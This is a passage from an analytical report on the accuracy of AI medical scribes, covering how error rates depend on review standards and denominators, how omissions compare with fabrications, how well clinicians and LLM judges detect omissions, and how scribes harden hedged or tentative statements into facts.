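| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
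| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%. The choice of model also matters, because GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Neither extreme is the true rate. A buyer worried about patient harm might care more about the strict count, while a clinician who has to tidy every draft might care more about the lenient one. Buyers can learn very little from an advertised error rate if the vendor doesn't state the review standard.

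Vachhani and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they let their judge accept reasonable inferences. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

### Does the standard explain the missing omissions?

Fox and colleagues think omissions were such a small share of their findings because of their method, not because the scribes were better. They have some good evidence for this, since the strict review accepted 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can check whether a fact is in the transcript, but has to judge whether the note needed a missing fact. A reviewer told to reject anything debatable will therefore reject most claims of omission.

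The researchers had GPT-5.5, one of the two original reviewers, re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. Of these, 26 had been rejected because the missing fact was immaterial or not required in this kind of note. Another 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This last reason is contestable, because a doctor who checks the allergy section may miss an allergy recorded in another section. Some other methods would count that allergy as missing.

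But strictness can't explain the whole gap. Omissions were only 28.2% of the errors accepted in the lenient review. Even if the reviewer had accepted every proposed error in the sample, omissions would have been 31.1% of the total, compared with Biro and colleagues' lower figure of 54%. Most of the difference must therefore arise before the final review.

The search method is one likely source of the difference. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts, while the others looked for errors such as wrong doses, false attributions and invented examinations. A rater who works from a list of expected facts mostly looks for missing ones. The importance filter might also have discarded a disproportionate number of omissions before any reviewer saw them, and nobody checked what it discarded.

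Differences between products may also explain why the counts differ. Biro and colleagues used one method on two scribes and found a 29-point gap, so products can differ this much. The scribes in the census were also newer, with notes from June and August 2026, whereas Anderson, Draper and Taylor all tested software from 2024 or early 2025. Newer scribes may leave out less, but testing this would require applying one method to both old and new notes, which none of these audits did.

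### Sentences, notes and visits

An error rate can look small or alarming depending on its denominator. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained hallucinations. Fifty doctors helped check the 12,999 sentences. Two clinicians reviewed each sentence, and a more senior clinician settled disagreements. Asgari and colleagues all work for the scribe vendor Tortus AI.

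A rate of 1.47% sounds like one bad note in seventy, but a note has many sentences. If a note has *n* sentences and each has an independent chance *p* of containing a fabrication, the chance that the note has at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, the chance that a 25-sentence note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853^25, or about 31%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the chance to 35%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that fewer than 2% of its sentences contain a hallucination even though about a third of its notes contain one.

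Errors are rarely independent. A scribe that mishears a drug's name may repeat the error in the history, the medication list and the plan. When errors cluster like this, the same number of bad sentences affects fewer notes. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, so at most 42% of the notes contained any. If every affected note had five, only about 8% would have been affected.

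The hallucinations in their data are clearly clustered. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and ways of working, each on 25 transcripts. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, and the researchers rejected that approach. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad designs and doesn't describe any particular product.

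The census provides a rough check on the formula's assumption that errors are independent. If its estimated 265 distinct errors had fallen at random across the 565 notes, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, but only 31% did. Independence is a tolerable approximation for the census, but it overstates the share of notes with errors.

Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45%. This is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, whereas the 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. Each transcript had about 110 sentences, nearly four times as many as the note. Per visit, the scribes omitted 3.8 sentences that mattered clinically and wrote 0.42 hallucinated ones. That is a ratio of nine to one, even though the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

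Even nine to one is only a rough guide, because a patient may take four sentences to describe one symptom, and a scribe may pack three invented details into one sentence. Counting omitted and invented facts would be better, but this study did not do that.

Studies that use the same unit can agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor reports 18%. This agreement may be partly luck, because the two teams defined and searched for omissions very differently.

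### Do clinicians write better notes?

Counting the errors in AI drafts doesn't show whether clinicians would have written better notes. Researchers who compare AI drafts with clinicians' notes often use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A rater scores each note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, for a total between 9 and 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. Many teams add or remove items, so a score of 36 may be out of 40, 45 or 50.

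*AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) describes the largest comparison, in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The scribes did worst on a visit about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. HealthDay (2026) reports that the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5.

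Some of the recordings were hard to follow. According to Federal Practitioner, two had accented speech, one had background noise and one had people talking through masks, and the gap was wider with noise and masks. The clinicians were also writing for a study rather than between appointments. Both factors may have made the scribes look worse than they would in an ordinary clinic.

An Australian hospital trial came to the opposite conclusion. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) ran an AI scribe silently in five outpatient clinics while the doctors wrote their usual notes, and compared the two sets of notes for 18 visits. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. The doctors' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy,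 at 4.83 out of 5 compared with 4.67.

This evidence is weak because it rests on 18 pairs of notes, all scored by one senior clinician on the project team. But the comparison with ordinary working notes matters most to a clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe. Both studies may be right, since a scribe could easily write a fuller note than a doctor with another patient waiting, and a worse one than a doctor who has time to do it properly.

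The Australian trial's staff survey used yet another unit, the share of clinicians who had ever noticed a hallucination during the trial. In that survey, 47% of respondents said they had, a figure that could be high even if very few notes contained one. Only a fifth of the clinicians who had seen hallucinations said they occurred frequently.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared notes from Suki, their employer's AI scribe, with notes that specialists wrote from the same 97 recordings. Reviewers who didn't know the source flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes, but they preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%).

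The specialists may have added unsupported statements to a fifth of their notes, as doctors have done before, or the reviewers may have flagged ordinary clinical inferences as hallucinations. In either case, the 11-point difference is more informative than the 31%, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both sets of notes. The 31% happens to match the headline figure of the census, but the census included errors of every kind, not just hallucinations.

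### Can raters agree on a score?

A more basic problem with the PDQI-9 is that raters often disagree about the same note. Walker and colleagues (2017), whose study Fox and colleagues cite, had 220 emergency department notes rated twice. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Other studies report good agreement, but the choice of statistic can explain some of this. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of raters scored AI summaries of telephone calls on eight PDQI qualities. They gave the same score 62% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.19, little better than chance. If nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, two raters will often match even if they disagree about which notes are better.

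Palm and colleagues measured how close the reviewers' scores were and found high agreement, though one cardiology reviewer was a consistently "hard grader". This had little effect on their comparison of the two kinds of note, since that reviewer scored both. It would matter a great deal in a comparison of cardiology with another specialty.

Notes can also score well despite many errors. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the scribe with the lowest error rate had the second-lowest PDQI-9 score of the five. The free product that got 46% of key facts wrong or left them out still scored 32.3 out of 45. A rater can see that a note is clear and well organised without noticing what is missing. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left out words or information, but their notes still received ratings of good or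 excellent.

The studies disagree on whether thoroughness is a strength of AI notes. Palm and Memon found that it was. Reddy found the reverse, and in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* thoroughness received the lowest average rating of ten qualities. A PDQI-9 total might help a clinic spot a disorganised scribe, but it is a poor measure of how much a scribe omits.

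### Which errors are most common, and which are worst?

Omissions probably outnumber fabrications, as they did in the audits by Biro, Anderson, Draper, Taylor and Asgari, which used quite different methods. The ratio is much less certain. It was nearly eleven to one for Draper and colleagues, who counted every missing clinical detail, and about three to two for Taylor, whose physicians counted only drafts that lacked something they would have written themselves.

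The census is the main exception, with 181 additions and 143 omissions, and its design favoured errors that a reviewer could check against the transcript. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* also got more items wrong than it left out. It could see the medicine packets as well as hear the conversation, which gave it a second source for details it might otherwise have omitted.

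There is weaker evidence that omissions outnumber all the false statements in a note, which include distortions of what somebody said as well as fabrications. Taylor's physicians reported 64 omissions, but 74 hallucinations and accidental inclusions combined.

Several of the audits rated how serious the errors would be if nobody corrected them. Three of them give separate figures for omissions and fabrications. Their definitions differ, but the pattern is the same:

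| Study | What counted as serious | Serious omissions | Serious fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Could change diagnosis or management | 286 of 1,712 (17%) | 84 of 191 (44%) |
| Draper and colleagues | At least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| Taylor | At least 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 | 7 of 64 (11%) | 9 of 41 (22%) |

Fabrications were two to four times as likely as omissions to be serious. This makes sense because many omissions leave out only minor details, while an invented diagnosis or drug gives the next clinician false information to act on.

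Omissions can still make up most of the serious errors. Draper and colleagues attributed 60% of all serious errors to omissions, because there were so many of them. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, serious omissions outnumbered serious fabrications by more than three to one. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors that Anderson and colleagues found involved omissions. Only Taylor's pilot had more serious fabrications than serious omissions, and the difference, nine to seven, is too small to mean much. So a clinician should worry more about a fabrication than about a typical omission, but a clinic that tackles only fabrications will probably leave most of the danger in place.

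All these ratings are opinions about what might happen, since none of the audits followed patients to see whether anyone came to harm. The audits also rated drafts, which a clinician might have corrected. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the patient's chart.

Medicines and allergies are the most consistent source of error. They accounted for the largest group of errors in the census, and medication errors were the most common kind in the study by Anderson and colleagues. Scribes both omit and invent this information. Two of the five products in that study left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, while one of the scribes in the census invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain. A check that looked only for false statements would catch the invented allergy but miss the omitted one.

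## Can a clinician or a second model tell what a draft has left out?

Having a clinician read and sign every note, the usual reassurance about AI scribes, does not reliably catch omissions. Neither does having a second language model check the note against the transcript. An automated check can be nearly useless at spotting omissions even if it is good at spotting false statements.

### Recall versus recognition

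A clinician can catch a false line in a draft by reading it and recognising that it is wrong. To catch an omission, they have to remember the missing fact from the visit and notice that it isn't in the draft. Biro and colleagues suggested in their audit that omissions may therefore be the hardest errors to catch, especially for clinicians who review their notes after seeing several more patients. This is plausible, but their audit didn't test it.

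A later experiment by Biro and another team comes closest to testing this, although it used replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-written drafts, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

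In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. The researchers suspect that seeing so many sound drafts made them less vigilant.

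Physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors in an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, who put the catch rate for both omissions and objective errors at about a quarter to a third. For example, five of the 20 physicians noticed the missed ketoacidosis.

This is only weak evidence against the recall argument. The physicians saw each patient's message along with the draft, so they had little to remember. They needed medical judgement to notice that a reply lacked an urgent warning, but a clinician checking a note for omissions also has to remember what the patient said an hour ago. The comparison also seems to rest on just two errors of each kind. The experiment suggests a more worrying problem with review in general, since most of the physicians missed even errors on the screen in front of them.

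Memory is probably only part of the reason clinicians miss omissions. In a 2026 study by Bedi and others, clinicians who had the source document beside them still found only 50.4% of the omissions.

### Do language models have the same weakness?

A second model, or LLM judge, can read the whole transcript, so it doesn't have to remember the visit. If forgetting is the only reason people miss omissions, a judge should find them easily.

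Language models have trouble identifying missing text even when the task is simple. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program could do the task perfectly, but the best model scored 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly named ones.

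The same kind of model is very good at spotting added text. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems instead of removing lines, the three models tested found almost all the added lines, with F1 scores of nearly 99.5%. Across poems and code, scores were 56.9% lower on average for omissions than for insertions.

Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs each piece of text against the others. A model can attend to a line that was inserted but not to one that was deleted. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker at each deletion, which supports this explanation. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

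Markers showing where text is missing can't help with checking a clinical note, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission. Notes are also harder to check than poems, because the reviewer has to decide which omissions matter.

### A benchmark with known omissions

To measure how well judges find omissions in notes, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one known fault. In 298 pairs the researchers removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. They used AI models to list the facts in each transcript, and repaired the clean notes until the notes matched the list.

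Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Of the attempts at complete removal, 44% failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

The researchers then tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model. The versions differed in what they had to check, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether they ran once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge ranked the flawed note below its clean version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

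The lowest omission scores overstate the problem, because four of the eight judges were told to check only whether the transcript supported the note, not whether the note had missed anything. The other four were also told to look for missing information, so their scores are a fairer test. They scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, which still shows that the judges are weak at detecting them.

A clinic never has a complete version of the same note to compare a draft against, so it needs a judge that flags notes with omissions much more often than complete ones. None of the eight judges did. Two of the judges that looked for missing information and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Of the judges that gave scores, the best at spotting omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes.

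### Remedies that failed

Telling a judge to look for missing information, changing its answer format and running it eight times all improved its rankings slightly, but none made its flags reliable enough to use on a single note.

Better instructions helped the judge a little. Composo, the researchers' company, already used a judge whose instructions included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". When that line was deleted, the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. With all three versions of the instructions, the judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

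The researchers also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. In one attempt, the winning version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations GEPA used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

These failures may reflect the test conditions as much as the limits of judges in general. The researchers made the judges answer without reasoning first, to match what companies can afford to run. A Gemini-family judge, whose reasoning they could not turn off completely, did much better with one of the same prompts, catching 19.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging 2.1% of the clean ones. When the researchers later counted any score below 10 as a flag, it caught 44.9%, with 9.6% false alarms, but they have no evidence that this threshold would work on other notes. Still, the choice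 of model could matter as much as the design of the check. The Gemini judge was also much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

"Is anything missing?" is hard to answer because it gives the judge nothing specific to look for. Checking whether a note mentions a penicillin allergy is much easier. The most successful methods replace the open question with many specific ones.

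*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compare AI summaries of a patient's history by what they omit. A language model lists the facts in a conversation, checks which ones the summary lacks, and weights each missing fact by importance. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. In the paper's example, a summary for a woman with fatigue and dizziness leaves out five facts, including her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and a trip to Vermont (0.1).

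The trip would matter much more if somebody suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry. The system therefore also scores each fact on how unusual it is as a clue. If *n* facts point to the same underlying process, each scores 1/*n*, so a fact that is the only clue to a process scores 1. The system takes the higher of the two scores for each missing fact and adds them up.

Three doctors agreed with the system 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing, and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The figure for importance may be too high, because the doctors saw the system's rating before giving their own.

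Fox and colleagues turned the same idea into a detector for individual notes. Their per-fact pipeline has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per visit. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, which leaves about 38. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
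3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The system then takes a second look at any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the invented visit about aching legs, the list should include the instruction to keep taking the statin, and the third step should find that the draft lacks it. Whether the system flags the note would depend on the grade from the second step.

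On a held-out set of notes, the fourth step's rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions. Flagging notes that contained a low share of the facts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes that share. The share averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

The other detector uses a single model call. Its prompt, which came from an early run of GEPA, has the judge list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. It did poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason through the list. With a larger reasoning allowance, it gave at least 90% of clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could treat any lower score as a flag. They ran it three times on each note and took the majority result.

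| | Per-fact pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single call finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but its flags are less useful. A clinician who is told that the note omits a clindamycin allergy can check that quickly, but one who is given a score of 9 has to compare the whole note with the transcript.

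A list alone is not enough. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omission pairs rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

The pipeline may have had an advantage in this test, since it looks for omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them. The researchers' best evidence against this is that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which system had made which judgment. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time, but was one of the researchers.

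A scribe could also use a list of missing facts to repair its draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds medical concepts in the transcript that the draft lacks, then tells a model to add every one that the transcript supports. The revised notes included more of what clinicians had written in their own notes, scoring up to 5.59 points higher on one measure and 7.08 on another. But these measures don't penalise unnecessary additions, and the system doesn't filter the missing concepts by importance. Therapists in one of the two datasets wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken, so a scribe that restored everything could easily make what they thought mattered hard to find.

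### What would happen with 1,000 notes?

Suppose that a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 154 of them have an omission, which is the rate that Fox and colleagues found in their census. If the detectors worked as well as they did on the benchmark, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 notes | Per-fact pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 38 | 57 |
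| Notes without an omission, flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Notes with an omission, missed | 116 | 97 |

With the single call, someone would have to recheck 109 notes to find 57 with omissions. Rechecking 109 notes at random would find only about 17. But the 891 unflagged notes would still include 97 with omissions. If the single call didn't flag a note, its chance of having an omission would fall from 15.4% to about 11%, so a clinician should not assume that an unflagged note is complete.

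The numbers would probably be quite different on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both detectors on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. Of these, 87 had a verified omission, and the census had found no errors in the other 174. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of the others. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second. At these rates, the single call would flag about 505 of the clinic's 1,000 notes, and 374 of those flags would count as false.

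The researchers warn that no threshold from the benchmark carries over to commercial notes. Each flawed benchmark note has a single planted gap, while a real note may be slightly incomplete in many places. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each commercial note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the census standard was strict enough to exclude errors that clinicians considered genuine.

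The single call became usable again when the researchers lowered its threshold to flag only scores below 8. It then caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. However, they chose this threshold using the same notes they used to measure the result. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on which scribe wrote the notes. A clinic would therefore need to set its own threshold, using notes from its own scribe that someone had already checked.

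### When the missing fact appears elsewhere

Both detectors fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears somewhere else in the note. In one example, the examination section no longer records a critical finding, but the clinician's impression still refers to it. Of the 57 benchmark notes with this fault, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four, about the same rate at which it flagged clean notes.

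It is debatable whether these are omissions, since the note does contain the fact, and a detector that does not flag them could be right. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs, so a reader might have to search the whole note for it. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan, which many readers would probably look at anyway.

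An omission, as defined here, is something the note does not record, so these faults are better described as misplaced text. They can still be dangerous. If an allergy appears only in the plan, a nurse who checks only the allergy list will miss it, and so will software that copies the list into another system.

Reclassifying these faults also makes the detectors look better. Without the 57 notes, the pipeline's detection rate on the benchmark rises from 24.6% to about 31%, and the single call's from 36.9% to 44%.

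Fox and colleagues propose that a detector look for misplaced facts by checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. The repair system by Hossain and colleagues would probably miss misplaced facts, because it treats a concept as covered if it appears anywhere in the draft.

### Checking what the note does say

Automated checks are much better at judging the statements in a text than at finding what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and others in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

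*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind, which splits a summary into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each. A language model then classifies each statement as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. In a test on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, the checker agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time.

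High agreement is easier to reach when the record clearly supports most statements. The clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time on statements that at least one of them thought the record did not support. So the overall agreement rate may be a poor measure of how well a checker handles doubtful statements, which are the ones a clinic most needs it to catch.

Even a perfect checker of this kind could not find omissions, because a summary of one true sentence would pass however much it left out. The per-fact pipeline can miss false statements, because adding an invented drug to a summary doesn't remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list. It scored only 0.66 on pairs with added or altered content, compared with 0.98 for the single call. A clinic that used the pipeline would therefore need a separate check for false statements.

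## What happens to hedges, options and withdrawn statements?

A scribe can record every symptom, drug and test from a visit and still mislead the next reader by dropping the word "maybe" from a diagnosis. Checks for missing facts or false statements may not catch the error, because the diagnosis appears in both the transcript and the note.

### What hedges are for

The next clinician can tell from a hedge what still needs doing. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. A hedge also keeps the diagnosis open, because a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" has more reason to ask what else might be causing the cough than one who reads "pneumonia".

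Patients hedge too, often about things only they can report. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* (Nissen, Meuter and Riedlinger, 2026) counted adverbs such as "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" in 39 recorded consultations at an Australian emergency department. Patients used 94 of these adverbs, 91 of them to express uncertainty. Of the 94, 56 concerned symptoms or medical history and 30 concerned timing. The count leaves out "I think", "might" and "sort of", so patients probably hedged a good deal more.

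One 73-year-old man said that his hip pain had started "maybe 3 or 4 weeks ago". The doctor repeated this back as a question without the "maybe", and the patient answered "Mmm". Nissen and colleagues reasonably see this as the doctor checking an estimate. But a scribe could easily use the doctor's version, even though "Mmm" doesn't show that the patient had become any surer.

Some hedges don't express doubt. In the same recordings, a doctor searching for a vein joked that she would "probably jinx" herself. A physiotherapist told a patient, "probably you can go home, if you are confident for now". The physiotherapist may have been unsure, or may have been leaving the decision to the patient. A scribe can't tell which, so the safest note keeps both the "probably" and the condition.

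### Whose uncertainty is it?

A note has to keep the patient's uncertainty, the clinician's uncertainty and the scribe's own uncertainty about what it heard apart. "Possible penicillin allergy" could refer to any of them, and each calls for a different response:

| Who is unsure | A clearer note | What the reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | "Had a rash as a child, unsure whether penicillin caused it" | Ask a relative or look in old records |
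| The clinician | "Reports penicillin allergy. Clinician doubts this, as the only reaction was nausea" | Arrange an allergy test |
| The scribe | "Answer to allergy question unclear on recording" | Ask the patient again |

The AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested often didn't flag uncertainty. For example, they invented names when they couldn't make out the real ones. The researchers didn't count how often the scribes flagged the gap instead.

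Speech recognition can also remove signs of uncertainty before drafting starts. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a University of Edinburgh review of research on scribes. According to the review, sounds such as "um" and "hmm" can carry information about uncertainty, but speech-to-text systems often mistranscribe them or leave them out. Silences don't appear in the transcript at all. If the speech software passes on only the wording it chose, the drafting model gets no indication that other wordings were possible.

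Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that one remedy could be to colour-code drafts, with green where the system is certain and yellow where it could not make out a word or found an internal conflict. This might work well for the scribe's own uncertainty, especially if the colour marked individual words. But it would not flag a hedge that the scribe recognised correctly and then left out. The draft would still be green, and the clinician might read it less carefully as a result.

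### How tentative statements become facts

Hardening affects more than hedges. A scribe can also turn an option, a plan or a withdrawn statement into a settled fact or a completed act. Fox and colleagues found several groups of such errors in their census:

| In the visit | In the note | Findings in the group | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient still had to book an electrocardiogram | The clinic performed it that day | 32 | 11 |
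| The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician prescribed both | 14 | 4 |
| The pain "started yesterday" | The pain started on a specific date | 44 | 17 |
| Something happened "last December" | It happened in December 2025 | 21 | 2 |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then withdrew it | The clinician applied the splint | 11 | 1 |

The most dangerous errors seem to be recording plans as done and options as prescriptions. Together they account for 46 findings, 44 of them critical under the study's clinical rubric, and all three products made such errors. A doctor who reads that the electrocardiogram was done will look for the result instead of making sure that somebody books the test.

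The dates are a weaker example. The scribes calculated "yesterday" from the day the researchers ran the recordings. In a real clinic, a scribe has the date of the visit and can reasonably convert "yesterday" to a date. It still shouldn't add "mid-morning", as one scribe did, when nobody mentioned a time. A single date also misrepresents "maybe 3 or 4 weeks ago". The reviewing models rated only two of the 44 date findings as highly important, although the clinical rubric classed 12 as critical.

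In the clearest case of a withdrawn statement, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same mistake. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors from one consultation, so they show that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

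This was the only one of the census's 17 groups that fitted no category in the researchers' scheme, which they drew from published classifications. The clinician mentioned the splint, so the scribe didn't invent it. A checker that searches the transcript for "thumb spica" will find it, but has to read further to find that the clinician changed their mind.

The scribe can usually leave a withdrawn statement out of the note. If a patient says "two weeks, no, since Easter", the scribe can write "since Easter". Options that the clinician rejected are worth recording, however, because the reason may be useful later. If a doctor proposes an antibiotic and then drops it because of an allergy, the next doctor would benefit from knowing about both the proposal and the allergy.

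The census probably undercounts hardening. One search, for plans and possibilities written as done or definite, produced 552 possible errors. The reviewing models accepted 25 of these, or 4.5%, the lowest rate for any type of error. The strict review standard probably contributed to the low rate, since how firmly a speaker meant something is often debatable. This may also explain why none of the 17 groups consists of tentative diagnoses written as firm ones, though these scribes may just have made that error rarely.

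Scribes can also weaken statements. In ten findings, a scribe recorded an urgent warning as routine follow-up. One clinician told a patient to get in touch urgently about any sudden weight gain, and the scribe attached this to the instruction about booking the next appointment.

### Do language models drop hedges when they summarise?

Experiments on written text suggest that language models often remove hedges. Du and colleagues gave three models 1,200 hospital documents and asked for either a handover summary for clinicians or a plain-language version for patients. When a diagnosis or finding appeared in the output, the models kept its original level of certainty 34% to 46% of the time. They made it definite 38% to 45% of the time and added doubt only 1% to 2% of the time.

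Those figures measure more than lost hedges, because over a third of the 9,184 phrases in the test were firm negatives, such as "no evidence of" a disease. Software extracted the phrases, and human reviewers judged only 82% of a sample to be correct. Even so, the models removed doubt much more often than they added it.

Misunderstanding hedges doesn't fully explain the models' failure. When asked to classify the certainty of individual phrases, one model was right 78% of the time. It did worst on "possible" and "probable", which it tended to confuse with neighbouring levels. Instructions to preserve hedges raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty to between 43% and 63%.

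Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from radiology reports, and used another model to compare the certainty of the two versions. Depending on the model and the task, certainty changed in 12.5% to 38.3% of the sentences. Four of the five models made statements more certain at least 1.5 times as often as they made them less certain. The fifth, Llama 3.3, did the reverse. Even the largest models tested from three companies changed the certainty of 19% to 27% of sentences when paraphrasing.

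For whole radiology reports, however, the rate was only 2% to 5%. Different denominators probably explain part of the gap between this and the results of Du and colleagues. Belem and colleagues counted every retained sentence, whether or not it originally had a hedge, while Du and colleagues counted only phrases with a marker of certainty or doubt. Belem and colleagues also haven't properly tested their whole-report method against human judgement. A clinic shouldn't treat either figure as the error rate of its own scribe.

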